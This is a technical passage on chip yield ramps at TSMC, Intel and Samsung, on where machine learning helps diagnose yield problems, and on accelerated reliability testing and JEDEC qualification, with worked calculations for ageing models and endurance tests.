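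In July 2026 TSMC reported that a test chip for A14, the node after that, had reached close to 90 percent of the intended device performance, and that close to 90 percent of its 256-megabit SRAM memories worked. Customers were also handing over designs ahead of schedule. TSMC plans to start risk production (small batches made to prove that a process works) in 2027, a year before volume production. Shilov's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026) reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage. Even so, Wei told investors that developing such a technology, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

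Even with a 90 percent memory yield, A14 could still be far from ready for large chips. TSMC didn't give the size of the memory, but if it covers a tenth of a square centimetre and has no spare cells, the Poisson formula gives about one defect per square centimetre. At that density, only 35 percent of 1 square centimetre dies and almost no 8 square centimetre dies would work. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because memory cells are packed more tightly than most circuits and so are more sensitive to defects.

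Intel's comparable process, 18A, had a harder start. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, said that yields were weak when he arrived and that he brought in outside help, according to Converge Digest. Intel began volume production of its Panther Lake laptop processors on 18A in the second half of that year. TrendForce (2025) reported in December that yields were still not "optimal" but improving by about 7 percent a month. In June 2026 Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, blamed part of the delay on trying to take too big a step. Intel had since stabilised the transistors' performance and then worked on yield month by month, as TechNews reported in *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026).

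In July the research firm BlueFin reported that Intel had solved the large differences in yield between 18A wafers, according to Design & Reuse's *Intel Resolves 18A Yield Variability; A Storm to Engulf Samsung and TSMC?* Intel's factories in Oregon and Arizona were by then processing 30,000 wafers a month. In November, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported that yield had reached 70 percent.

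The December and November figures cannot both be right if yield rose by seven percentage points a month, because that would add 77 points in 11 months and yield ended at 70 percent. If yield instead grew each month by 7 percent of its previous value, it roughly doubled, from 33 percent to 70. Intel would then already have been selling Panther Lake processors when only about a third of the dies worked. The average gain would be 3.4 points a month, a little less than the 4.2 points in the 2003 roadmap. That is a respectable pace for a process with much longer cycles. The calculation assumes a steady monthly gain and the same definition of yield at both dates.

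Higher yield has not yet made the factories profitable. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, describes progress on the process as an incomplete measure of Intel's recovery. Outside customers have also been slow to sign up. Intel moved 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, into risk production in June 2026, and in November Tan announced what he called the first customer, without naming it. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, notes that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it planned to use 18A-P.

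Intel's next process, 14A, suggests that faster yield improvement may do little to shorten a development schedule. In August 2026 Zinsner said that defect density was falling faster than planned, and faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm, which dates from the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* reported that Intel still planned risk production for the second half of 2027 and volume production for 2028. Intel had already committed to 2028 in July (Shilov, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, 2026). In May, however, TrendForce (2026) reported that Tan expected risk production in 2028 and volume production in 2029. Intel may have brought the schedule forward by a year, or the May dates may have referred to chips for outside customers.

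Intel has time for about four consecutive 120-day wafer cycles between Zinsner's remarks and the start of 2028. It also needs finished designs, enough machines and completed reliability tests, and a lower defect density does little to speed up any of these. By November, Intel had released version 0.9 of the design kit, the files customers need to design chips for the process, up from version 0.5 in May.

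Less is public about Samsung's 2 nm process. *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Samsung's foundry business could approach full use of its factories in the second half of the year. *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) says that the delivery schedule of Tesla's AI5 chip and possible orders from Broadcom depend on the new factory in Taylor, Texas. AI5 had reached tape-out for that factory by mid-July, according to a headline on Design & Reuse. An ordinary lot with a 120-day cycle time could not finish before November, so it is too early to judge the chip's yield.

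| Process | Latest public evidence on yield | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | "Excellent progress" in 2025, no figure | Since the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| TSMC A14 | Close to 90% of test memories work (July 2026) | Planned for 2028 |
| Intel 18A | 70%, type of yield not stated (November 2026) | Since the second half of 2025 |
| Intel 14A | Defects falling faster than on any node since 22 nm (August 2026) | Planned for 2028 |
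| Samsung 2 nm | Yield still "a hurdle" (August 2026) | Ramp under way in Texas |

### Why published yields are hard to compare

Companies can report several different numbers as yield. 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) points out that Intel's CEO, Tan, didn't say whether his 70 percent figure for Intel 18A counted dies that work, dies that also meet their speed and power limits, or dies that Intel can sell. In the industry, yield usually means the share of dies that pass basic electrical tests.

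A company's reported yield can be much higher than the share of its dies that become full-speed products. If 95 percent of wafers survive the factory, 70 percent of their dies work, 90 percent of those are fast enough and 97 percent survive packaging, the company could truthfully report a yield of 70 percent, but only 58 percent of the dies it started would become full-speed products. TechInsights reports that Intel's customers bought more lower-grade dies during a processor shortage. One commentator attributed Intel's higher yields to this "yield salvage", but TechInsights concluded that yield itself had also improved.

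Yield also depends on die size. A process that yields 70 percent on a 1 square centimetre die would yield only about 6 percent on an 8 square centimetre die in the Poisson model, or 15 percent in the negative binomial model with a clustering parameter of 2. Intel's figure alone is therefore not enough to tell how well 18A would yield for a large AI processor.

Defect densities have similar problems. Tom's Hardware points out that inspection machines have improved since 2010, so Intel may count different things as defects now than it did at 22 nm. A fast fall in defect density may also start from a high level. A process that goes from four defects per square centimetre to one has removed three quarters of them, but the large die still yields only 0.03 percent.

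### Where machine learning fits into the loop

Factories can use machine learning at almost every step between inspection and the fix. Chipmakers rarely publish how many days this saves, and public accounts of the ramps at TSMC, Intel and Samsung don't separate its effect from other improvements. The savings in this table are therefore estimates based on the 72-day loop.

| Method | Input | Output | Likely saving |
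|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Microscope images of defects | Type of each defect | Hours, perhaps a day |
| Virtual metrology | Sensor data from a machine | Predicted film thickness or feature size | One or two days per wafer, and earlier warnings |
| Wafer-map analysis | Positions of failed dies | Type of pattern and similar past wafers | Hours |
| Root-cause search | Machine histories and test results of many lots | Ranked list of suspects | Up to about nine days |
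| Language-model agents | All of these, plus reports and manuals | Explanations and proposed experiments | Part of the same nine days, or a whole loop if they prevent a wrong diagnosis |

### Classifying defect images

The 2003 roadmap already called for software that could automatically sort defects into 10 to 15 types with 85 percent accuracy. Modern neural networks can learn from images what engineers had to specify for earlier programs, which should make the networks easier to adapt to a new process.

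Classification software can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable on rare defects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a fatal type of residue, and the software finds 95 of them but also mislabels 2 percent of the other images as residue. It then reports 293 residues, of which only about a third are real, so an engineer has to check them again. During a ramp, the important defect may also be one the software has never seen, in which case it has to recognise that the image fits none of its categories.

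The time saving is limited because the microscope has to take the pictures first. It takes about 14 hours to capture 10,000 images at 720 an hour. A person who needs five seconds per image would also take about 14 hours to sort them. Instant classification would save less than two working days, and even less if the person sorts while the microscope is running.

### Virtual metrology

Virtual metrology means predicting a measurement instead of making it. While a machine deposits a film, its sensors record temperature, pressure, gas flow and power. The factory measures the film on some wafers and trains a model to predict its thickness from these records. The model can then estimate the thickness of the film on every other wafer.

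If each of 70 layers has a measurement that delays the lot by an hour, measuring takes about three days. Skipping half the measurements would save a day and a half out of 120. Early warning of machine drift could be worth more. If a factory measures one lot in ten and the machine drifts just after a measurement, nine lots, or 225 wafers, can go through before the next measurement. A good model could detect the drift after the first lot.

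Virtual metrology's predictions become less reliable when the machine changes. After a chamber is cleaned or gets a new part, the same sensor readings may correspond to a different film, so the factory needs some real measurements to correct the model. A new process also starts with few measured wafers and frequent recipe changes. Virtual metrology therefore probably works best in stable production, when the yield ramp is nearly over.

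### Wafer maps and the search for a cause

A wafer map shows which dies failed and how. A ring of failures near the edge may point to an uneven film, and a thin curved line may point to a scratch. Software can group thousands of maps by pattern and find earlier wafers that looked similar. This helps more when a faint pattern appears on only a few wafers in each of many lots, because nobody would have looked at those wafers together. It saves little time on any one wafer, since an engineer can recognise a clear ring in seconds.

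Accuracy can again be misleading. If 85 percent of wafers have no pattern, a program that labels every wafer "no pattern" is right 85 percent of the time. How many real patterns the program finds, and how soon, should matter more to a factory.

Once engineers know which wafers share a problem, software can compare the machines that processed them. This is difficult because 1,400 process steps with five machines each give 7,000 combinations of step and machine. Suppose one combination lowers yield by 10 percentage points, yield varies between lots with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a fifth of the lots go through each machine. With data from 25 lots, about 160 harmless combinations would look at least as bad by chance. With 100 lots, the expected number falls to 0.2, so the faulty machine will usually stand out.

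These odds improve with more lots or more knowledge of the process, but not with a faster computer. If physical analysis shows a residue that only ten of the steps could have left, the number of combinations falls from 7,000 to 50, and even 25 lots are enough to narrow the search to the faulty machine and about one other. The team can then send a few wafers through both machines to find out which one is faulty. AI can probably improve diagnosis most by combining the statistics with chemistry.

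### Language-model agents

Connecting the different kinds of evidence has long been slow. In 2003, the ITRS described factory data as scattered across separate databases used by different groups, and engineers' analysis of it as "highly manual and exploratory". Language models are well suited to this work. An agent can write the database queries, read old failure reports, compare a microscope image with a machine's history, and propose a way to split the next lot that would show which of two explanations is right. It can also investigate dozens of minor yield losses that engineers have no time for.

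The danger is a convincing but wrong explanation, which can delay the team by another 72 days. A company could measure this risk without making any wafers by giving an agent the records of several hundred old investigations, as they stood before anyone knew the cause, and counting how often it names the right cause. The company would have to withhold the later reports from the agent, and results on old cases would be weak evidence of how well it would diagnose faults in an entirely new material. The test would still be a much better guide to time saved than general benchmarks of scientific knowledge.

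### Suppliers' claims of halved ramp times

The yield-software company PDF Solutions advertises that it can raise learning rates "by up to 2x" and cut ramp time "by up to 50%". These figures are consistent, since doubling the learning rate halves the time needed. But in the same text the company also claims a gain in learning rate of up to 200 percent or more, which would triple the rate and cut ramp time by two thirds. It doesn't name the customers or say what it compared their ramps with.

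PDF Solutions also says it has worked on more than 100 yield ramps since 1999. With so many, the best result is a poor guide to the typical one. If ramp times vary around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the best of 100 ramps will finish about 50 percent early even if PDF Solutions' help has no effect. The average across all of them would be much more informative.

Halving the number of learning cycles is possible in the right circumstances. PDF Solutions uses special test chips to reveal several sources of yield loss at once, which could save cycles, and better diagnosis could save more. In the earlier model of hidden faults, doubling a fix's chance of success from 30 to 60 percent halved the number of cycles for a team that tried one fix at a time, but saved little for a team that tried five in parallel. PDF Solutions would therefore help most at a factory that was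 doing badly.

Intel's 18A ramp can't establish whether machine learning makes yield rise faster. Yield improved after Tan brought in outside help, but Intel also changed its priorities, gained another year of experience and made many more wafers. A better test would compare how long similar products at one company took to go from 30 to 80 percent yield with and without machine learning, using the same definition of yield.

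## Accelerated ageing tests and the models behind them

A chip that works on its first day may fail after two years of use. Manufacturers can't wait ten years to check that a chip lasts that long, so engineers test samples at higher temperatures, at higher voltages or through faster cycles than in normal use, and calculate the normal lifetime from the results. The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use equivalent to one hour of testing.

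Depending on that factor, the six weeks of a 1,000-hour test could stand for three years of use or for fifty.

### Arrhenius's law

Chips often wear out because atoms move or chemical bonds break, and heat usually speeds up both. In the late 1800s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius found that reaction rates are proportional to $e^{-E_a/kT}$. Here $T$ is the absolute temperature in kelvin, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ electronvolts per kelvin), and $E_a$ is the activation energy, the barrier that an atom has to overcome before it can react or move. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

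$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

For a test at 125 °C (398 K) and normal use at 55 °C (328 K), the Arrhenius acceleration factor is $e^{6.22 E_a}$, where $E_a$ is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV). At 0.7 eV, one hour of testing is equivalent to about 78 hours of use.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | 1,000 test hours stand for |
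|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 57 years |

*Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), a standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's main standards body, uses the 0.7 eV case as its example. It warns that nine years may be too short for some applications.

The temperature in normal use matters just as much, and many processors run hotter than 55 °C. For a chip that runs at 85 °C, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is only 9.8. A 1,000-hour test then represents 1.1 years of use, and showing that the chip survives five years of continuous work would take about six months. Engineers can shorten the test by also raising the voltage, if they know how voltage affects the damage.

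Strictly, Arrhenius's law applies only to a reaction with one step. Escobar and Meeker (2006) explain in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* that most real failures involve several steps with different activation energies, and that engineers hope one of these steps controls the overall speed. Engineers can rarely confirm this over the whole range from test to normal use.

### Insulator breakdown

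An insulating film a few nanometres thick separates a transistor's gate from the current it controls. The electric field across this film slowly breaks bonds, creating defects at random places. Eventually enough defects line up to form a path through the film, and current starts to leak. The leak heats the film and creates more defects, until the path conducts so well that the transistor no longer switches.

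*Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists four rival models of how an insulator's time to breakdown depends on the electric field across it. For a film of fixed thickness, the field is proportional to the voltage $V$. To see how much the choice of model matters, suppose an insulator lasts one hour at 1.5 V and ten hours at 1.4 V, and the product will run at 1.0 V. All four models can fit both measurements exactly.

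| Model | Lifetime is proportional to | Prediction at 1.2 V | Prediction at 1.0 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $e^{-\gamma V}$ | 1,000 hours | 11 years |
| Square root | $e^{-\alpha\sqrt{V}}$ | 1,300 hours | 29 years |
| Power law | $V^{-n}$ | 1,700 hours | 86 years |
| Reciprocal | $e^{G/V}$ | 3,200 hours | 1,100 years |

The models' predictions of lifetime in normal use differ by a factor of a hundred. A further test at 1.2 V would show which model is most accurate, but the devices would take between 6 and 19 weeks to fail. A manufacturer in a hurry can assume the exponential model, which predicts the shortest life, and accept a lower operating voltage or a thicker film than the product may need.

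Experts have disagreed about these models for decades. In *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, Blish and Durrant (2000) preferred the exponential model to the reciprocal one because it fitted long tests at low fields better, but only for silicon dioxide thicker than about 4 nanometres. *Current Overview of Statistical Fiber Bundles Model and Its Application* (2021) favours the power law and cites studies that reject the exponential law for both thin and thick oxides, though it says an exponential curve fits some of the data reasonably well. Babu and colleagues associate the exponential model with thick oxides, the power law with very thin ones and the square-root model with the insulation between wires. The 2025 *Reliability Handbook* from KIOXIA, a large maker of flash memory, still describes none of the models for gate insulators as "established as authoritative".

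### Threshold drift and hot carriers

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. If the gate stays under voltage for a long time, especially when hot, charge gets trapped in the insulator and bonds break where it meets the silicon. The threshold then rises and the transistor slows down. Engineers call this bias temperature instability. Babu and colleagues give the shift under constant voltage as

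$$\Delta V_{\text{th}} = B\, V_G^{\,\Gamma}\, e^{-E_a/kT}\, t^{\,n}, \qquad n \approx 0.17$$

where $V_G$ is the gate voltage, $t$ the time under stress, and $B$ and $\Gamma$ are constants of the process.

With such a small exponent, the drift slows over time. A shift of 20 millivolts after 1,000 hours grows to only about 43 millivolts after ten years under the same conditions. Engineers can therefore measure the early drift and extrapolate, without waiting for a transistor to fail. But the small exponent magnifies errors in the predicted lifetime. If the real shift is 10 percent larger than the model predicts, the transistor reaches its limit in 57 percent of the expected time. Some of the shift also disappears when the voltage is off, so a test at constant voltage overestimates the damage in a circuit that switches on and off.

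Hot-carrier damage comes from electrons that gain a lot of energy as they cross the transistor. Some enter the insulator near the far end of the channel, where they get trapped or break bonds. Blish and Durrant model the lifetime of the common n-channel type as

$$t_{\text{fail}} = B\, I_{\text{sub}}^{-N}\, e^{E_a/kT}$$

where $I_{\text{sub}}$ is a small current into the silicon underneath, which indicates how many energetic electrons there are, and $N$ is usually about 3. The activation energy is negative, between −0.1 and −0.2 eV, so the damage is worse in the cold. In their example, going from 50 °C to −40 °C makes the transistor age eight times as fast, and raising the current tenfold adds a factor of 1,000.

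A hot test can therefore miss hot-carrier damage, so JEDEC has a separate low-temperature test for it. But Blish and Durrant mention reports that the effect of temperature on $I_{\text{sub}}$ reverses below 2.5 volts. Modern processors run at about 1 volt or less, so engineers have to recheck old rules when the transistor changes, even for silicon.

### Metal migration in wires

Electrons flowing through a very thin wire push some of its metal atoms along. Where atoms leave faster than others arrive, a void grows and can break the wire. Where they pile up, they can touch a neighbouring wire. This is electromigration, and its standard lifetime model is Black's equation, which dates from the 1960s:

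$$\text{MTTF} = \frac{A}{J^{\,n}}\, e^{E_a/kT}$$

MTTF is the mean time to failure, $J$ is the current density (current per unit of cross-sectional area) and $A$ depends on the material and shape of the wire. For copper, Babu and colleagues give an exponent $n$ of 1 to 2 and an activation energy of 0.8 to 1.2 eV. In a test at five times the normal current density, the current alone speeds up failure 5 times if $n$ is 1 and 25 times if $n$ is 2.

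A strong current also heats the wire. If engineers overlook this heating, they attribute its effect to the current and get an exponent well above 2, which makes them overestimate how long the wire will last at normal current. A change of metal requires new measurements. When KIOXIA compared copper and aluminium wires made to the same design rules, the copper lasted about ten times as long. The company says there is still no clear explanation of the path the copper atoms take.

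### Package fatigue

A chip, its solder and its package expand by different amounts when they warm up. Each time the device heats and cools, the joints between them bend slightly, and cracks can grow. The Coffin–Manson model gives the number of temperature cycles to failure as

$$N_f = C\,(\Delta T)^{-q}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the temperature swing. Blish and Durrant give a $q$ of 1 to 3 for solder and other ductile metals, and 6 to 9 for brittle materials such as silicon and glass.

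Suppose a package warms and cools by 40 degrees once a day in use, and by 180 degrees in each test cycle. With an exponent of 2 for the solder, one test cycle is equivalent to about 20 daily cycles, so 500 test cycles represent about 28 years of use. For a brittle film with an exponent of 6, one test cycle is equivalent to about 8,300 daily cycles. So the same test can be barely long enough for one part of the package and far too severe for another.

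Faster cycling also does less damage per cycle, because solder deforms slowly under load. A refinement called the Norris–Landzberg model corrects for this using roughly the cube root of the cycling rate. At 48 test cycles a day, this reduces the 28 years to under 8, before a further correction for the highest temperature in each cycle.

### From one mechanism to a whole product

These formulas usually predict an average or median lifetime, but customers care about the first chips to fail. Blish and Durrant give an example in which half the chips last 100 years. If the logarithms of the lifetimes have a standard deviation of 0.7, about one chip in 800 fails within 12.5 years. If the standard deviation is 1.4, the same share fails within 19 months. A test therefore has to measure the spread of lifetimes as well as the average or median.

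Engineers then add up the failure rates from all the mechanisms. JEDEC's *Global Standards for the Microelectronics Industry* lists a 2016 document, JEP122H, that recommends this method and gives activation energies and acceleration models for known mechanisms. If insulator breakdown, electromigration and package fatigue cause 20, 10 and 20 failures per billion hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips should have about 44 failures a year. The sum leaves out undiscovered mechanisms, so the estimate for a new device may be much too low.

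### Why the stress can't rise without limit

With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, Arrhenius's law gives an acceleration factor of about 10,000 at 250 °C relative to use at 55 °C. Ten years of use would then take less than nine hours to test. In practice, a different failure mechanism may become dominant before the chip gets that hot.

Suppose a chip can fail through two mechanisms, one with an activation energy of 1.0 eV and the other with 0.5 eV. At 125 °C, the first causes failure after 1,000 hours and the second after 5,000. Engineers who test at that temperature see only the first and predict a life of 57 years at 55 °C. But cooling slows the second mechanism much less, so the chip fails after about 13 years. The two mechanisms are equally fast at around 85 °C, where each would cause failure after almost three years. To detect the second mechanism, the engineers would have to run a test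 for longer than most development programmes could wait, or recognise early signs of the damage.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at two currents and six temperatures. At the highest current and temperature, the diodes began to fail in a new way. Engineers included those results at first, but the lifetimes they calculated for normal use were physically impossible, so they had to leave those results out. It was fortunate that the error was obvious, because a wrong but plausible lifetime might have gone unnoticed.

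Higher test temperatures can slow some failures. As a wafer cools after manufacture, its metal wires and the material around them shrink by different amounts, which leaves the wires under mechanical stress. This stress can move metal atoms even without a current. Heating the chip helps the atoms move but also relaxes the stress, so the damage is usually fastest somewhere between 150 and 250 °C. JEDEC warns that storage tests above 180 °C can suppress this mechanism, and that too much heat can create voids that would not otherwise form.

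Escobar and Meeker quote the reliability specialist Ralph Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but dismissed much larger ones as "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By that standard, even the usual factor of 78 needs good evidence. Blish and Durrant's example for insulator breakdown compares a test structure at 300 °C and twice the normal field with an office computer, which gives a factor of 20 billion. One second of that test would represent more than 600 years of use. Manufacturers can compare such estimates for silicon transistors with decades of experience of chips in use, but they have no such experience with a new device.

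### Why a new device takes longer to test

If a company makes a smaller version of an established memory cell, and failed samples show the same damage as before, it can start from the known activation energy. One test at one temperature may be enough to confirm the expected life. For a new device, JEDEC advises against using the standard tests unchanged if engineers suspect new failure mechanisms. They should first find out how each mechanism responds to stress.

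Blish and Durrant describe how to measure the activation energy of a failure mechanism. Engineers run devices to failure at several temperatures and plot the logarithm of the failure rate against $1/T$. If a single mechanism is at work, the points lie on a straight line whose slope gives the activation energy. The engineers also have to open failed devices from each temperature group to check that the damage is the same. If voltage also affects the failure rate, they need to test devices across a grid of temperatures and voltages.

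All the groups can run at once, but the mildest test sets the calendar. Suppose devices fail after 200 hours at 150 °C.

| Test temperature | Time to failure at 0.7 eV | Time to failure at 1.0 eV |
|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 8 days | 8 days |
| 125 °C | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 100 °C | 16 weeks | 47 weeks |

Testing at 100 °C takes extra months, but it makes the extrapolation more trustworthy and may reveal a failure mechanism that does not appear in the hotter tests. Suppose engineers test only at 125 and 150 °C, and chance variation makes the ratio between the two lifetimes 30 percent too high. The activation energy then comes out 0.15 eV too high, and the acceleration factor from 125 to 55 °C is 2.6 times too large. With the same error in the ratio between the lifetimes at 100 and 150 °C, that factor would be only 1.6 times too large.

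The calculations take seconds, so faster analysis would save almost no time. Engineers can save time by measuring gradual damage and stopping the test before the devices fail, as they did with the light-emitting diodes. A lifetime model learned from data might also let them predict more from early measurements, if the later damage follows the same course.

### Resistive memory: how long the data last

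Resistive memory stores data in memristors, usually by moving oxygen atoms in a thin oxide film to open or close a conducting path. Retention is how long the stored value stays readable. Heat shortens retention because it speeds up the atoms' gradual drift back.

*Hydrogen‐Stabilized Self‐Rectifying Memristor Arrays for Reliable Multilevel Synapses in Transformer‐Based Keyword Spotting* reports an activation energy of 1.41 eV and a retention of 12.2 years at 85 °C, extrapolated from tests at higher temperatures. With this activation energy, the data would last about 1.6 hours at 200 °C. If a company measured that time correctly but the true activation energy were 1.31 eV, retention at 85 °C would be 5.5 years.

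The estimate also applies to the easy task of telling a high resistance from a low one. The same device can store 64 levels, which a chip for neural networks would need to keep distinct. The researchers tracked those levels for 1,000 seconds (17 minutes). The levels remained distinct, but this does not show that they would stay distinct for years.

A small change in a material can require new tests. *Pr1–xCaxMnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* gives an activation energy of 1.29 eV for one memory material and 1.12 eV after calcium replaces a tenth of its praseodymium. If both versions retained data for the same time at 200 °C, the original would retain it almost four times as long as the modified version at 85 °C.

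According to *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware*, retention also depends on the stored resistance level and the pulses that set it, and it gets worse as the cell nears the end of its life. Testing three temperatures, three resistance levels and three degrees of wear requires 27 combinations. Most of these tests can run in parallel, but engineers have to wear a cell down before they can test its retention in that state.

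Raising the voltage to speed up an ageing test is risky. *Self-Rectifying Memristors for Beyond-CMOS Computing* explains that high voltages make the conducting paths grow unevenly and heat the film, which can change its crystal structure or damage its boundary with the electrodes.

### Ferroelectric memory: how often a cell can switch

Ferroelectric memory stores data in a crystal whose positive and negative charges are slightly displaced from each other. A voltage pulse reverses the direction of this displacement, called polarisation, and the two directions represent 0 and 1. Most current research uses films of hafnium oxide, which chipmakers already know how to deposit. Endurance is the number of times a cell can switch before it stops working reliably.

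*Wake‐Up and Fatigue under Electrical Cycling in HfO2‐Based Ferroelectrics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the polarisation of these films first grows as cycling begins, then stays stable, then declines, until the insulator breaks down. Several processes interact during cycling, including the movement of missing-oxygen defects, charge trapping and changes in crystal structure. An extrapolation from the first cycles could therefore predict that the memory will keep improving.

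Liu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Zirconium‐Rich Strategy in Ultrathin Hf0.5Zr0.5O2 toward Back‐End‐of‐Line‐Compatible Ferroelectric Random Access Memory*, tested a film less than 6 nanometres thick that works at 1.0 V. At up to 1.5 V, it survived as many as $10^{11}$ cycles and wore out gradually. Above about 1.5 V, it failed by sudden breakdown. An accelerated test of the gradual wear could therefore raise the voltage by only about half a volt.

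At 1.0 V the capacitors survived more than $10^{10}$ cycles at room temperature and more than $10^7$ at 125 °C. Both figures are lower limits on lifetime, so they can't establish the activation energy. Treating them as actual lifetimes would give about 0.7 eV, but the true value could be higher or lower. To measure it, the researchers would have to keep cycling at each temperature until the capacitors failed.

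Results from a simple capacitor also may not apply to a complete device. *Endurance Paradox in Hafnium-Oxide-Based Silicon-Channel Ferroelectric Transistors* reports that ferroelectric hafnium-oxide capacitors switch well over $10^{10}$ times, while transistors that use the same materials typically start to lose their stored signal after only $10^3$ to $10^5$ cycles. A team that tested only capacitors could overestimate a transistor's endurance by a factor of 100,000 or more.

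Improving the average cell may not help a large memory much. *Back-end-of-line-compatible low-voltage operation in Hf0.5Zr0.5O2 ferroelectric film enabled by in-situ lanthanum doping* reports that adding lanthanum raised the breakdown voltage by 45 percent, but the results from ten capacitors also varied more. The weakest cells matter most in an array of a billion, and very little can be learned about them from ten samples.

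### How long it takes to count write cycles

An endurance test takes at least the number of cycles multiplied by the time per cycle:

$$10^{12} \times 100\ \text{ns} = 10^5\ \text{s} \approx 28\ \text{hours}, \qquad 10^{15} \times 100\ \text{ns} = 10^8\ \text{s} \approx 3.2\ \text{years}$$

Testing more cells in parallel doesn't reduce the number of writes each cell must undergo. A million cells written $10^9$ times each add up to $10^{15}$ writes, but if every cell wears out at $10^{12}$ writes, the test won't detect it.

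Published endurance figures may partly reflect how long researchers were willing to wait. At the 100 kHz that Liu and colleagues used, $10^{10}$ cycles take 28 hours. *Vanadium-Doped Hafnium Oxide* reports $10^{11}$ cycles without failure at 1 MHz, which also take 28 hours. For retention, the same researchers monitored their capacitors for about 110 days at room temperature and 10 hours at 85 °C, then extrapolated to ten years, which is 33 times as long as the first test and almost 9,000 times as long as the second.

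Faster pulses would shorten the test, but the result is valid only if the cell still switches fully. At 1.0 V, the film that Liu and colleagues tested needs 4.2 microseconds to switch 80 percent of its polarisation. Pulses of 100 nanoseconds would leave most of it unswitched, so the cell would seem to last longer than it does. At 100 kHz, reaching $10^{15}$ cycles would take 317 years. A production cell would be much smaller and should switch faster, but engineers would still have to show that rapid cycling causes the same damage as normal use. Escobar and Meeker mention copier parts that last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a quick test would overestimate their life.

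For memories that keep their data without power, JEDEC generally limits cycling to what a manufacturer can do in 500 hours, which at 100 nanoseconds per cycle allows $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ cycles. But if the memory is divided into blocks, at least one block in each device has to reach the full specified number of cycles, however long that takes.

A cell that has to survive $10^{15}$ writes in ten years is written once every 315 nanoseconds on average. A test that writes every 100 nanoseconds is therefore only about three times as fast as normal use, and takes 3.2 years. A memory controller can reduce the number of writes each cell must survive by moving frequently changed data from cell to cell. If it spread the writes evenly over 1,000 cells, each would need to survive only $10^{12}$, and the test would take 28 hours.

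## Qualification tests, sample sizes and the calendar they impose

Counting $10^{15}$ writes is an extreme case. For an ordinary processor, the longest test in a standard qualification lasts 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Many chipmakers follow JESD47, JEDEC's list of stress tests for new products, whose current revision, JESD47M, was published in August 2025. The table shows the main requirements for a chip in a plastic package from the 2009 edition. Some limits may have changed since then.

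| Test | Conditions | Chips | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operating life | Running at 125 °C or more, at maximum supply voltage | 77 from each of three lots | 1,000 hours |
| Low-temperature operating life | Running at 50 °C or less | 32 from one lot | 1,000 hours |
| High-temperature storage | 150 °C, without power | 25 from each of three lots | 1,000 hours |
| Humidity | 85 °C, 85% relative humidity, with power | 25 from each of three lots | 1,000 hours |
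| Humidity, faster alternative | 110 or 130 °C, 85% relative humidity, with power | 25 from each of three lots | 264 or 96 hours |
| Temperature cycling | −55 to 125 °C | 25 from each of three lots | 700 cycles |

No chip is allowed to fail, and a chip counts as failed if it misses its electrical specification, even if it still works. The operating life test wears out transistors and wires. Hot storage speeds up slow chemical changes, humidity causes corrosion, and temperature cycling opens cracks. A short version of the operating life test, called burn-in, screens out chips that would fail early, as IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025) explains.

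The temperature cycling test appears to leave a wide margin for servers. JEDEC's 2009 edition assumes that a server lasts 11 years and cools by 40 degrees 44 times in that period, four times a year, while 700 test cycles represent about 14,000 such swings. An AI processor whose work keeps stopping and starting may go through far more than 44. Soldering a package to a circuit board can also change the stresses inside it, so a separate JEDEC guide from 2023 recommends further tests on mounted chips if the effect is unknown.

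### Qualifying a process and qualifying a product

A foundry qualifies a process by measuring how fast the known wear mechanisms damage small test structures. It uses the results to set the voltages and currents that designers may use. The foundry can start testing these structures months before it has a complete product, while yield is still rising.

A company making a product on a qualified process doesn't have to repeat those measurements. JEDEC also lets it take the test chips from one lot instead of three, and test only a third of the usual sample if the part is unique and expensive. A new AI processor on TSMC's 3 nm process can therefore skip much of the work that a new device would need.

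Later changes that require a new qualification include a different gate material, a different lithography wavelength and a move to a production line not yet qualified for the process. JEDEC treats shrinking the smallest feature by more than 20 percent as a new process. Adjustments within the range the manufacturer has already specified don't count as major changes, so an AI system could keep tuning recipes inside that range without restarting the tests.

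### Cars and optical components

The goal of AEC-Q100, the car industry's qualification standard for chips, is zero defects, according to NASA. The standard requires 800 chips from each of three lots for the early-life test alone, though manufacturers may reuse data from similar products. onsemi's *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2018) reports that 231 chips ran at 125 °C without a failure for 2,016 hours, or twelve weeks, which is twice the usual JEDEC time.

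Individual customers can add their own requirements. Chip Scale Review (2020) gives a requirement of 10,000 operating hours for engine control in a combustion car, and warns that customer-specific requirements can delay a product or even force changes to it.

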